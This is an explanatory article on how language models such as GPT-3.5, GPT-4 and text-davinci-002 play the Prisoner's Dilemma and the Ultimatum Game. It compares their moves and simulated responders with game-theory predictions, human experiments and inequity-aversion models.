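# How language models play the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Ultimatum Game when given simple prompts

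## The two games, what theory predicts and what people do

The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Ultimatum Game come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The Prisoner's Dilemma models cooperation between two people who would each gain by betraying the other. The Ultimatum Game models bargaining in which one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma go back to 1950, and Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze ran the first Ultimatum Game experiment in 1982. In both games, people regularly depart from the choices that would earn a purely self-interested player the most.

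Since 2022, researchers have also had large language models play the two games. These models are programs, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that learn to continue a passage of writing by training on a very large body of text. A few lines of text describe the rules, and the model writes its move. The models often cooperate, make generous offers and refuse low ones, much as people do. A model might play this way because it worked out the consequences of each move, recalled what it had read about two famous games, or acted out a character that the researcher described to it. Judging between these explanations requires knowing both what a self-interested player would do and what people do.

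### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below, in dollars, come from *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (Guo, 2023), a study of GPT-4.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 200 each | 0 for you, 300 for the other |
| **You defect** | 300 for you, 0 for the other | 100 each |

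If the other player cooperates, you earn 200 dollars by cooperating and 300 by defecting. If the other player defects, you earn nothing by cooperating and 100 dollars by defecting. Defecting pays 100 dollars more in either case, so for a player who cares only about money it is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other player does. Since the other player faces the same payoffs, both defect and earn 100 dollars each, although they would have earned 200 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

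When two players repeat the game with each other and both know the number of rounds, theory predicts that they will defect in every round, even though each can answer a defection in one round with a defection in the next. Backward induction shows why by solving the last round first. In round five of five, there is no later round in which to reward or punish anyone, so both players defect, as in the one-shot game. In round four, both know that they will defect in round five whatever happens now, so only the round-four payoff is at stake, and defection again earns 100 dollars more. The same argument covers rounds three, two and one. Each player finishes with 500 dollars, half of what five rounds of mutual cooperation would have brought. Defection in every round is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies that are best replies to each other at every point the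 game could reach.

Players who try to sustain cooperation usually cooperate only if the other player has cooperated. Tit-for-tat, the best-known rule of this sort, cooperates in round one and then copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger also begins with cooperation, but after a single defection by the other player it defects for the rest of the game. If the other player defects only in round two, tit-for-tat defects in round three and returns to cooperation in round four, while grim trigger defects from round three onward.

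Knowing which round is last matters a great deal. If each round instead leads to another with some fixed probability, two players who both use grim trigger can be in equilibrium. With the payoffs above, that probability must be at least one half. Below that, the 100 dollars gained by defecting today outweighs the expected total loss from earning 100 dollars less in each later round. People do not always play as the theory predicts. *Facing the Grim Truth*, a paper on play against robot opponents, notes that its subjects sometimes cooperate in a one-shot dilemma, and that a significant proportion always defect when grim trigger could support cooperation.

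### The Ultimatum Game

A proposer offers to split 100 dollars with a responder. If the responder accepts, each takes the share proposed. If the responder rejects, both get nothing.

Backward induction begins with the responder, who moves last. A responder who cares only about money accepts an offer of 10 dollars, or even one dollar, because the alternative is nothing. The proposer foresees this, offers one dollar and keeps 99. An offer of zero, however, leaves the responder indifferent between accepting and rejecting. Fehr and Schmidt point out in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* that a game with a smallest unit of money therefore has two subgame perfect equilibria. In one, the proposer offers nothing and the responder accepts; in the other, the proposer offers the smallest unit and the responder would have rejected an offer of zero.

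A responder might announce that they will refuse anything under 40 dollars. If the proposer believed this, 40 dollars would be the best offer, and the two strategies would form a Nash equilibrium. This equilibrium is not subgame perfect, because once the proposer has offered 10 dollars, refusing would cost the responder 10 dollars.

Playing five rounds with the same partner does not change the prediction. In round five, a refusal cannot influence later offers because there are none. A responder who takes any positive amount will therefore accept one dollar, so the proposer offers one dollar. Because the round five offer is already determined, refusing a low offer in round four cannot improve it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. The proposer ends with 495 dollars and the responder with five.

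### How people play

People play the Ultimatum Game very differently from how theory predicts. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the money on average and that responders rejected 16% of offers. In the ten sets of experiments that Fehr and Schmidt tabulate, about 71% of offers gave the responder between 40% and 50% of the money, and fewer than 4% gave less than 20%. Proposers rarely offer more than half, and responders are more likely to reject lower offers.

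The studies behind these averages varied widely, with mean offers from 26% to 58% and rejection rates from zero to 40%. The lowest mean offer came from Henrich's experiment with 21 Machiguenga participants in the Peruvian Amazon. Oosterbeek and colleagues found no significant differences between world regions in what proposers offered, once they allowed for differences in experimental design, but responders in Asia rejected more than those in the United States. Many countries contributed only one or two studies, so their figures are weak benchmarks.

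Larger stakes make surprisingly little difference to offers. Moving from the smallest stake in the meta-analysis to the largest, which was worth more than a sixth of the country's yearly income per head, lowered the share offered by less than six percentage points. Rejections did become rarer as the stakes rose. Rejection rates were also about 13 percentage points higher when responders stated in advance which offers they would refuse (the strategy method) than when they answered one actual offer.

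*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) provides the fullest record of how people play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It reanalyses the raw data from five earlier experiments and reports a new one. In these experiments, a person plays a game of several rounds with one partner, then starts another game with someone else. Comparing a person's first game with their last separates the habits they bring from what they learn.

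The temptation to defect varied between experiments because their payoffs differed. One way to measure it is to divide the extra money from defecting on a cooperator by the extra money that mutual cooperation brings over mutual defection. In the dilemma above, this is (300 − 200) / (200 − 100), or 1. The "easy" version of the experiment by Embrey and colleagues had the same ratio, so it is the closest human comparison, although a lone cooperator did somewhat worse in their version. The three older ten-round experiments are by Andreoni and Miller, by Cooper and colleagues, and by Bereby-Meyer and Roth.

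| Experiment | Rounds | Temptation | Cooperation in round one: first game, last game | Cooperation in final round: first game, last game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embrey and colleagues, easy | 4 | 1.00 | 45%, 45% | 18%, 0% |
| Embrey and colleagues, easy | 8 | 1.00 | 57%, 88% | 26%, 9% |
| Andreoni and Miller | 10 | 1.67 | 36%, 86% | 14%, 0% |
| Cooper and colleagues | 10 | 0.44 | 60%, 67% | 20%, 27% |
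| Bereby-Meyer and Roth | 10 | 2.33 | 61%, 93% | 22%, 7% |

Roughly half of inexperienced players cooperate in round one, and experience raises that share in the longer games. Cooperation then declines towards the end of the game. With practice, people settle on what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies, cooperating conditionally up to some round and defecting from then on. Once players have learned to play this way, the first defection moves earlier from game to game, as backward induction would suggest, but so slowly that much of the cooperation survives. A five-round game falls between the four-round and eight-round rows, so it is reasonable to expect about 50% cooperation in round one and about 20% in the final round from people new to it.

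### Reputation and concern for the other player

Economists usually give two explanations for this cooperation. One is reputation building, in which a self-interested player cooperates early to encourage the partner to cooperate later. The other is concern for the partner's payoff, out of altruism or a sense of fairness.

The reputation account needs only a little doubt about the partner. Say you think your partner either plays tit-for-tat or always defects. If you defect in all five rounds, you earn 700 dollars against tit-for-tat (300 once, then 100 four times) and 500 against a constant defector. If you play tit-for-tat for four rounds and defect in the fifth, you earn 1,100 against tit-for-tat and 400 against a constant defector. The cooperative plan therefore earns 400 dollars more if your partner plays tit-for-tat and 100 less if your partner always defects, so it earns more on average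 whenever the chance of meeting tit-for-tat exceeds one in five. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson developed the general argument in 1982 that uncertainty about what kind of player one faces can sustain cooperation for a number of rounds, even among players who care only about their own money.

Andreoni and Miller tested the idea by changing what subjects could believe about their partners. In one condition, subjects had a 50% chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat, and they cooperated more there than in any other condition. Subjects who met a new partner every round, and so could not build a reputation, cooperated less than 30% of the time by the end. Cooper and colleagues also found less cooperation in one-shot games than in ten-round games, but significantly more than none. They concluded that both motives influenced subjects and that neither explained all of the data.

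A known final round helps to show why a player cooperates. A player who cooperates only to build a profitable reputation should defect in that round, because no rounds follow. Cooperation there must come from something else, such as concern for the partner, habit or a mistake about the game.

### Inequity aversion

Fehr and Schmidt put a concern for fairness into a formula in 1999. They assume that some people dislike unequal outcomes, and dislike them more when they are the one behind. For two players, let x be a person's own payoff and y the other player's. The person's utility, the quantity they try to make as large as possible, is

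U = x − a · max(y − x, 0) − b · max(x − y, 0)

The weight a measures how much a player dislikes having less than the other player, and b measures how much they dislike having more. At most one of the two penalties applies at a time. Fehr and Schmidt assume that b is at least zero, less than 1 and no larger than a. When both weights are zero, the formula describes the self-interested player of the earlier sections.

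A responder who accepts an offer of s dollars, where s is less than 50, ends up 100 − 2s dollars behind the proposer, who keeps 100 − s. The utility of accepting is s − a(100 − 2s), and the utility of rejecting is zero because both players get nothing. The responder therefore accepts only if s is at least 100a / (1 + 2a), which is 33.33 dollars when a = 1. A responder with a = 1 refuses 33 dollars, since 33 − (67 − 33) = −1, and accepts 34, since 34 − (66 − 34) = 2. The threshold rises with a but never reaches 50, so an equal split is always acceptable.

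Fehr and Schmidt then chose a spread of weights that fits the human evidence on the Ultimatum Game. They suppose that 30% of people have a = 0, 30% have a = 0.5, 30% have a = 1 and 10% have a = 4. The thresholds are zero, 25, 33 and 44 dollars. A proposer who cares only about money, and who knows these proportions but not the individual responder, can work out what each offer is worth:

- An offer of 25 dollars succeeds with 60% of responders and earns 45 dollars on average.
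- An offer of 33.33 dollars succeeds with 90% and earns 60 dollars.
- An offer of 44.44 dollars succeeds with everyone and earns 55.56 dollars.

The selfish proposer should offer a third. A generous offer is therefore weak evidence that the proposer is generous, because a selfish proposer who feared rejection would also make it. A rejection in a one-shot game is better evidence that the responder cares about fairness, because the responder gives up money and gains nothing in return. In a game with several rounds, even a rejection is ambiguous, because the responder may be hoping for a better offer in the next round.

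In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the weight b matters most. If the other player cooperates, cooperating gives each player 200 dollars, for a utility of 200, while defecting gives 300 against zero, for a utility of 300 − 300b. Cooperation is at least as good if b is 1/3 or more. If the other player defects, cooperating gives zero against 300, for a utility of −300a, while defecting gives each player 100, for a utility of 100. Defection is then better for every possible value of a. An inequity-averse player with a large enough b therefore cooperates with a cooperator and never with a defector, which is conditional cooperation even when the player doesn't consider the future.

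But the players move at the same time, so this player has to guess what the partner will do. Someone with a = b = 0.6 should cooperate only if they think the partner is at least 78% likely to cooperate. In Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, only 40% of people have a b above 1/3, so strangers who knew this would all defect in a single round. Some people do cooperate with strangers in one-shot games, so inequity aversion is at best a partial explanation of human play.

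A later meta-analysis, *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022), combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found a mean of 0.467 for a and 0.331 for b. A responder with the mean a would refuse offers below about 24 dollars. The mean b is almost exactly 1/3, the value at which cooperating with a cooperator becomes worthwhile in this dilemma, so modest differences between people or small changes in the payoffs could change whether someone cooperates. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that people also care whether an unequal offer was meant unkindly, but they leave intentions out of the formula to keep the model simple.

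### How researchers put a game to a language model

Researchers give a language model the same information that a person in a laboratory would read on a screen. This text is called the prompt, and the model replies in text instead of pressing a button. Guo's prompts for GPT-4 contain most of the important parts of such a prompt.

The prompt first gives the rules, including who the players are, what each can choose, and the payoffs for every combination of choices. Guo also sets a goal, "to maximize your total payoff over 5 rounds", and calls the choices "cooperate" and "defect". Those words have moral overtones and make the Prisoner's Dilemma easy to recognise for any model trained on text about it. Some researchers prefer neutral labels such as "Option J" and "Option F", which do not reveal which choice is cooperation.

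Many prompts add a persona, an instruction about what sort of player to be. Guo asks the model to pretend to be a human with three features: "payoff maximization", "strategic thinking", and either "fairness concern" or "selfishness". The instruction appears in the system message, which sets the model's general behaviour, and again at the end of the user message, which gives the details of the current round. The player does not learn the other player's persona.

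In a repeated game, the prompt must also include the history, because each request to the model starts from scratch. Before each round, a program adds the moves and payoffs of all past rounds, the running totals and the number of rounds left, then sends the whole prompt again. The opponent may be another copy of the model, with the program passing moves between the two, or a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat.

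The prompt then specifies the form of the answer, so that a program can read it. Guo requires one line with two fields, "reasoning" and "decision", in that order. The order matters because a language model produces text piece by piece, and what it has already written influences what comes next, so reasons written first influence the move. The same model can play differently when it must answer with a single word and has no written reasons to build on.

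Temperature is a setting outside the prompt that controls how random the output is. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. At temperature 0 it nearly always takes the most likely piece, so repeated runs give mostly the same answer. At temperature 1, which Guo used for the games, it picks each piece with the probability it assigned, so the same prompt can lead to cooperation in one run and defection in another. A cooperation rate of 60% over 100 such runs describes the spread of answers from one model, whereas the same rate among 100 people may mean that 60 of them are cooperators and 40 are not.

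The stakes also differ, because a model plays for dollars that exist only in the text, while Oosterbeek and colleagues included only human studies that used real money. Their averages of 40% offered and 16% rejected come mostly from a first or only round, so they are more comparable to a one-shot prompt than to five rounds against the same partner.

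## Simulated responders in the Ultimatum Game: Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022

In an early Ultimatum Game experiment, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai had language models finish a sentence about a named person who had just received an offer, rather than play the game directly. The researchers then compared the acceptance rates of these simulated people with those of real people. They call this method a Turing Experiment in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, which first appeared in 2022 and was published in 2023.

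The name "Turing Experiment" comes from the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer, because the whole experiment has to run as a computer procedure. Aher and colleagues contrast it with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to convince a judge that it is a single person. A Turing Experiment simulates a group of participants in a study and compares the results with human ones. A program supplies details of the participants, such as their names, and the experimental condition, such as the size of an offer. The output is a record of what each simulated participant did. Aher and colleagues simulated the Ultimatum Game and three other studies. One tested sentences that readers tend to misread, one was Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, in which an experimenter orders participants to give someone electric shocks, and one asked participants to estimate general-knowledge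 quantities.

### A sentence about Ms. Huang

The Ultimatum Game prompt begins with Ms. Huang having to decide whether to accept or reject a proposal. It then gives the rules, under which Mr. Wagner proposes how to split 10 dollars. In the sample prompt, Mr. Wagner takes 6 dollars and offers her 4. The last line is an unfinished sentence, "Ms. Huang decides to", and the model supplies the next word.

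The program varied the names and the offer, which ranged from 0 to 10 dollars in whole dollars. Aher and colleagues took 500 surnames from US census data, 100 from each of five racial groups, and put "Mr." or "Ms." before each to make 1,000 names. These allow about a million pairings. To get a balanced sample, they matched each surname with five others, one from each group, and used all four combinations of titles. This gave 500 × 5 × 4 = 10,000 pairs, with each name appearing as the responder ten times. With eleven offers per pair, there were 110,000 different prompts.

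Aher, Arriaga and Kalai tested five OpenAI models, which they ranked by price and claimed capability. The highest-ranked, text-davinci-002, belongs to the GPT-3 family and is older than ChatGPT.

### Predicting a choice and making one

Guo's prompts, described in the previous section, tell GPT-4 to act as a player and give it a goal. The prompt about Ms. Huang instead presents a story, without giving the model a role or a goal. A model trained to continue text should write "reject" if a person in that story would probably reject the offer. Similarly, a novelist who would accept 2 dollars can write about a proud character who turns it down.

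*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) makes a similar distinction between a simulator (the model plus the procedure that samples its text) and the characters it produces. A character can appear to have beliefs and preferences, but on this account the simulator has none. A person who refuses money in a one-shot game probably cares about fairness. When a model writes that Ms. Huang refuses, the concern for fairness belongs to Ms. Huang, and the refusal is evidence of what the model has learned about how people behave.

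A model's own tendencies can affect what its characters do. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, had six models play characters from 40 stories. At each of 3,846 decisions, they removed the character's personality and goals from the prompt, kept the facts of the situation, and compared the actions before and after by how forcefully the character behaved. In about three-quarters of the decisions, the action chosen without the personality was one the personality would allow anyway. The assigned character changed the outcome in fewer than one decision in five. Ms. Huang has only a title and a surname, whereas those characters had detailed personalities, so her choice may depend even more on the model's tendencies.

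It is therefore risky to use a model's prediction about a character to forecast how the model itself would play. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ABHBench*, a test built on moral dilemmas from a video game, argue that a model's third-person moral judgments cannot predict its own behaviour. In the Ultimatum Game, *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that three of four newer models, asked as responders, would accept less money than people do. Aher and colleagues tested different models, so the change of role may not be the only reason the results differ.

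A model can also be asked to forecast the result of a whole experiment. In *Automated Social Science* (2024), researchers simulated an auction with model-played bidders and then asked a model to predict its results. On average, the predicted effects were 13.2 times larger than the simulated ones. A model can therefore produce a pattern of individual choices without being able to describe that pattern correctly when asked.

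### From word probabilities to an acceptance rate

Aher and colleagues did not need to sample thousands of answers to each prompt, because they could read off the probabilities that the model assigned to the two permitted answers, "accept" and "reject". These seldom add up to exactly 1, because the model also gives some probability to other words. The sum of the two is the validity rate, Z:

Z = P(accept) + P(reject)

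Dividing by Z turns the two numbers into shares that add up to 1:

Acceptance probability = P(accept) / Z

Suppose that after "Ms. Huang decides to" the model assigns a probability of 0.57 to "accept", 0.38 to "reject" and 0.05 to all other continuations together. The validity rate is 0.57 + 0.38 = 0.95. The acceptance probability is then 0.57 / 0.95 = 0.60, and the rejection probability is 0.38 / 0.95 = 0.40. Sampling the model's answers and discarding the invalid ones would give the same shares if the number of samples were unlimited. With 100 valid samples, the estimated acceptance rate would typically be off by about five percentage points.

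Now suppose that the probabilities are 0.06 and 0.04. The acceptance probability is again 0.60, but the validity rate is only 0.10. Nine times out of ten the model would have written something else, perhaps that Ms. Huang asks for more money. The calculation discards those responses, so the 60% figure is a poor guide to what the model would normally write.

Reading probabilities this way can be misleading for models trained to follow instructions. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the answer that such models rated most probable as a first word with the answer they gave in full text, and found mismatches of over 60% in some cases. One reason is that a model may begin with "Sure", or refuse to answer. This is less of a concern for the sentence about Ms. Huang, because it stops where a verb should come next and the best model put 99.5% of its probability on the two permitted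 verbs.

The method also doesn't let the model reason before it chooses. In slides about the experiment, Aher and colleagues show a longer completion in which Ms. Huang, offered 3 dollars, decides to "reject the offer because it isn't fair". The explanation comes after the word "reject", so unlike an explanation in Guo's format, it cannot have influenced the decision.

### Tuning prompts for validity

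The wording of a prompt can change a model's answers a great deal, so researchers can fool themselves. If someone tried twenty versions of the Ultimatum Game prompt and reported only the one whose acceptance rates looked most human, some of the match would come from the selection. Scientists call this p-hacking, after the p-value, a common measure of statistical significance.

To avoid tuning their prompts towards the result they hoped to reproduce, Aher and colleagues revised them to raise the validity rate, without looking at that result. They named the valid answers in the opening lines and avoided phrases that led to unwanted continuations, since models often repeat phrases from the prompt. They ran the full experiment and tested the hypothesis only once the validity rate was close to 1. The validity rate does not depend on which valid answer the model favours, so it is the same whether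 the model gives acceptance 90% and rejection 10% or the reverse.

For the same reason, a high validity rate doesn't show that a simulation is realistic. A prompt can produce "accept" or "reject" every time and still bias the model towards one of them. Aher and colleagues varied the names and amounts in the Ultimatum Game but report no comparison between different wordings of the rules, so the experiment cannot show how much its result depends on the wording.

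### The acceptance curves

Only text-davinci-002 produced responders whose answers depended on the offer in the way that people's do.

| Model | Validity rate | Simulated responders |
|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | 88.0% | Nearly always accept, whatever the offer |
| text-babbage-001 | 93.8% | Nearly always accept, whatever the offer |
| text-curie-001 | 99.4% | Nearly always reject, whatever the offer |
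| text-davinci-001 | 98.6% | About 60% accept 0 dollars and all accept 10, with little sensitivity to the offer overall |
| text-davinci-002 | 99.5% | Rarely accept 0 or 1 dollar, almost always accept 5 or more |

Two models' simulated responders accepted nearly every offer, whatever its size. The simplest explanation is that "accept" was a likely word after this prompt and the amount offered had little effect on it. A self-interested player in game theory would also accept any positive offer, but would gain nothing by accepting zero, which these models accepted about as often as other amounts. Text-curie-001 similarly tended to answer "reject" whatever the offer, although its validity rate was almost as high as the best model's.

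Aher and colleagues compared their simulated responders with summary findings from two book chapters, so the comparison covers only the general pattern of human behaviour. The best model matched that pattern. According to the meta-analysis *Social preferences across different populations*, most people reject offers of 20% or less. The model's responders were also divided over low offers, and nearly all of them accepted equal splits.

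Simulated participants' average response can be similar to people's even when their individual responses are distributed very differently. In *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026), simulated participants' responses varied 20 to 300 times less than people's.

Aher and colleagues tested whether names had a consistent effect by checking whether pairs of names with an unusually high acceptance probability at one offer also had one at other offers. The correlations were above 0.9 among offers of 1 to 4 dollars and among offers of 6 to 9 dollars. The researchers took this as support for using names to represent different individuals. However, the titles "Mr." and "Ms." had such a large effect that they could explain much of the correlation, in which case the names would mostly distinguish a few groups rather than individuals.

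### Men, women and an offer of two dollars

Simulated men accepted a 2 dollar offer from a simulated woman about 60% of the time on average, while simulated women accepted the same offer from a man about 20% of the time. Changing the two titles in the prompt was enough to produce this gap. Each group included thousands of name pairs, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Acceptance rates were similar for pairs of two men and pairs of two women.

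Aher and colleagues connect the result to the "chivalry" hypothesis, that men are more accepting of offers from women. The human study they cite, Eckel and Grossman's *Chivalry and Solidarity in Ultimatum Games* (2001), only partly supports the model's pattern. In that study, people were more likely to accept an offer from a woman, but women were also more likely than men to accept a given offer, and pairs of women almost never failed to agree. In the simulation, women accepted the 2-dollar offer less often than men overall, and pairs of women behaved much like pairs of men.

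Other evidence from human players makes a gap of 40 percentage points look even less realistic. Li, Qin and Houser (2018), in *Revisiting gender differences in ultimatum bargaining*, repeated an earlier experiment at a US and a Chinese university and found little evidence of gender differences at either. The model may have exaggerated a real but inconsistent tendency, or drawn on how stories portray men and women. Aher and colleagues warn that a simulation can reflect the biases of the people who wrote the training text. The size of the effect also seems to depend on the model, since *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found only small shifts in Google's Gemma-7B.

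### Knowledge of people, and where it came from

The experiment tests whether a model can reproduce how people respond to offers. The program sets every offer, so no model has to predict what a responder would refuse. Each prompt describes a single encounter, so reputation and retaliation cannot affect the choice. Even a purely self-interested responder only has to check whether the offer is above zero. The human-like curve of text-davinci-002 is therefore not evidence of backward induction or any other strategic reasoning.

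The experiment also cannot show whether the models' answers come from a general understanding of people or from memory of the research. A Turing Experiment is supposed to use a model with no prior data from the study in question, but Aher and colleagues acknowledge that these models had almost certainly trained on descriptions of such experiments. They therefore wrote new material for their three other experiments: 24 sentences for the reading test, an obedience scenario to set beside Milgram's, and five general-knowledge questions. They did not vary the Ultimatum Game in this way, and kept its standard rules and a sum of 10 dollars. Using an unusual sum, or a story with the same payoffs in a different setting, would have been a simple check, and later studies of contamination make such changes.

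Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Social Alignment*, argue that writing in the third person removes the concern about contamination. In their version of Milgram's study, they say, the model predicts what "The Teacher" would do instead of repeating psychology papers' judgments about what is right. This addresses only one form of contamination, because a model could also have learned what a participant does from published reports of what participants did.

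Two results count against simple recitation. The weaker models gave flat curves, so if they were trained on similar text, that alone was not enough. And a model that only repeated published acceptance rates would not be expected to treat men and women so differently. More likely, text-davinci-002 combined some knowledge that people resent low offers with associations with the titles, but we can't tell from the experiment how much of that knowledge came from accounts of the game.

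These results come from models that have long since been replaced, and later models did not consistently improve on them. Aher and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 only on the general-knowledge task, where most simulated participants gave exactly correct answers to obscure questions, such as the melting point of aluminium. They suspect that training models to be more truthful made the simulated people less realistic. In the Ultimatum Game, Zakazov and colleagues found that several newer models switched from rejecting offers to accepting them more abruptly than people do. They suggest that this may be due to heavier training on human feedback or the absence of names from their prompts.

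## GPT-3.5 plays both games against itself: Guo, May 2023

In the first version of *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, from May 2023, Guo had two copies of gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, play five rounds of each game against each other. The model was a player here, whereas in Aher's experiment a model completed a sentence about someone else's decision. A later version of the paper used GPT-4 and told it to be fair or selfish.

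Guo ran two treatments of each game. In both treatments, Guo asked the model to pretend to be a human with the features "payoff maximization" and "strategic thinking". One treatment added a third feature, "social preferences", economists' term for caring about what other people receive. The two copies of the model always had the same features. Guo ran 300 games per treatment, or 1,200 in all, at temperature 1.

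### Instructions that pull in two directions

The prompts repeatedly told each player to maximize its total payoff over the five rounds. A player with social preferences therefore had to earn as much as possible and also care about the other player, but the prompts did not explain how to balance the two goals. Guo also did not define social preferences. An altruistic responder might accept a low offer because refusing would also cost the proposer money, while an inequity-averse responder might refuse it.

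The request to pretend to be human also makes the results harder to interpret, because a model can comply either by working out a good move or by imitating how it has read that people play. More recent prompts encourage imitation more strongly. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of open models, describes the player as "a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies". If a model cooperates after reading that, it may be imitating someone who reasons poorly, even if it could work out the optimal move itself.

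Guo's prompts also asked the model to "think step by step" but to answer in a fixed format without giving its reasoning. Responders could write only "accept" or "reject". The model therefore had little opportunity to reason step by step before each move, though the opening message did invite it to reflect on how a human with these features might behave.

### Offers and refusals

| Ultimatum Game | With social preferences | Without social preferences |
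|---|---|---|
| Mean offer, out of 100 dollars | 34.5 | 32.0 |
| Offers accepted | 69% | 57% |
| Accepted after the offer rose | 93% | 75% |
| Accepted after the offer fell | 37% | 37% |
| Mean change in the offer after an acceptance | −3.1 | −4.3 |
| Mean change in the offer after a rejection | +1.9 | −0.3 |

The model offered about a third of the money on average, more than the minimal offer that backward induction predicts and somewhat less than the 40% that Oosterbeek and colleagues found among people. A selfish proposer should also offer a third to the population that Fehr and Schmidt described, so these averages are not evidence that the model cared about the responder.

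The proposers do not seem to have predicted very well how their partners would respond. With social preferences, responders accepted about 90% of offers of at least 50 dollars and about 40% of offers below 30. At those rates, an equal split earns the proposer about 45 dollars on average and an offer of 20 earns about 32, so low offers were a poor choice even for a proposer who cared only about money. Yet the average offer rose only between the first and second rounds, then fell in every later round and ended below 30 dollars.

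*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) reports a similar decline in a simulation where 300 pairs of model-played characters bargained for ten rounds. Their mean offer fell from 40.0 in the first round to 26.9 in the tenth.

GPT-3.5 rejected offers far more often than people usually do. It rejected 31% of offers when given social preferences and 43% when not, compared with about 16% in the human meta-analysis. The players without social preferences were told to maximize their payoffs, but rejections cost them about 214 of the 500 dollars available in an average game, compared with about 155 dollars for the players with social preferences.

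Much of the gap between the model and people may come from playing the same partner repeatedly. Slembeck (1999), in *Reputations and Fairness in Bargaining*, had people play the Ultimatum Game repeatedly against the same opponent. They disagreed more often than people who met someone new each round, and a significant number of them were "tough" players. According to Guo, Slembeck's subjects accepted 62.1% of offers, between the model's 57% and 69%, so the model's overall acceptance rate looks quite human by this comparison. But Slembeck's subjects tended to accept offers more often as the game went on, while the model accepted them less often in the treatment with social preferences.

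With social preferences, the model also accepted 93% of offers that were higher than the previous one, but only 37% of those that were lower. Part of this difference must come from the size of the offers, because offers that have just risen tend to be larger than those that have just fallen. To separate the effect of the change from the effect of the size, Guo would have needed to compare equal offers that followed different ones, such as 35 dollars after 30 and 35 dollars after 40.

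Cooper and Dutcher (2011), in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, made a similar comparison for people, using data from seven papers. They found that people were less likely to accept a given offer if the previous one was larger. Their subjects met different proposers from round to round, so anger at a particular partner for becoming less generous does not fully explain the effect. Guo notes that the effect is weaker in people than in GPT-3.5 and calls the model's responders "overly sensitive" to changes in offers.

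A responder might reject a low offer to get better ones later. The table suggests that this rarely increased the responder's total earnings. With social preferences, offers fell by 3.1 dollars after an acceptance and rose by 1.9 after a rejection, a difference of 5 dollars. Even if a rejection in round one caused this whole difference, and the difference lasted for the remaining four rounds, the responder would have gained 20 dollars, less than the typical offer it had to give up. Without social preferences, the offer hardly changed after a rejection.

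The last round gives a clearer test, because responders who refuse for strategic reasons should become more accepting then. In the ten-round simulation described above, rejections peaked at 19.0% in round seven and fell to around 2% by the end, which fits this explanation. Rejections by GPT-3.5 with social preferences rose instead, probably in part because the offers kept falling.

Social preferences made responders more willing to accept. Offers were slightly higher in that treatment, but responders also tended to accept offers of similar size more often. This fits altruism better than inequity aversion, which would make a responder refuse more low offers. Guo considers the existence of a difference more informative than its direction, because "social preferences" could mean either altruism or inequity aversion.

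### Extra help with the Prisoner's Dilemma

Guo found that GPT-3.5 had more trouble understanding the Prisoner's Dilemma than the Ultimatum Game, so the prompts for the dilemma contained several additional aids:

- Before the game, the model answered four questions about its own payoffs, one for each combination of choices. The game continued only if the answers were right.
- Two guidelines advised the model to reflect on the payoffs and to consider how its choice might influence the other player in later rounds.
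- In every round, the prompt told the model to think carefully about the pros and cons of both options.
- From round two, the prompt also told the model to review the history and consider how to maximize its payoff in the remaining rounds.

Economists often give human subjects test questions too. With a language model, the questions and correct answers also repeat the payoffs for it. However, the model can pass this test by looking up four numbers. None of the questions asked it to compare its two options, which it would need to do to see that defection is the dominant strategy.

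The instructions called the two choices A and B and did not name the game. According to the paper's main text, the payoffs were those from the first section divided by 100: 2 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defected, 3 for the defector and 0 for the other.

The prompt printed in the appendix, however, gives both players 0 points for mutual defection. A player facing a defector then earns nothing either way, so defection is no longer strictly better in every case. Backward induction also no longer rules out cooperation. For example, the players could cooperate for three rounds and then take turns defecting in the last two. A player who defected early would gain 1 point but could lose the 3 points they would have earned on their turn to defect. The zero may only be a typing error in the appendix, but if the prompt given to GPT-3.5 contained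 it, the experiment did not test a true Prisoner's Dilemma.

### A human average with an unusual pattern

GPT-3.5 cooperated in 40% of its choices when instructed to have social preferences and in 34% without that instruction, so the instruction had a fairly small effect. With it, both players cooperated in 20% of rounds and both defected in 40%. Without it, the figures were 17% and 48%.

These averages are well within the human range. In the experiments that Embrey and colleagues analysed, people playing their first game of four to ten rounds cooperated between 17% and 52% of the time, depending on the payoffs and the number of rounds. A first game is the fairest comparison because GPT-3.5 began every game with no memory of earlier ones.

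In all of those human experiments, people cooperated more in the first round of their first game than in its last round. GPT-3.5, by contrast, cooperated least in round one. Its cooperation jumped in round two, and between 30% and 40% of players still cooperated in round five.

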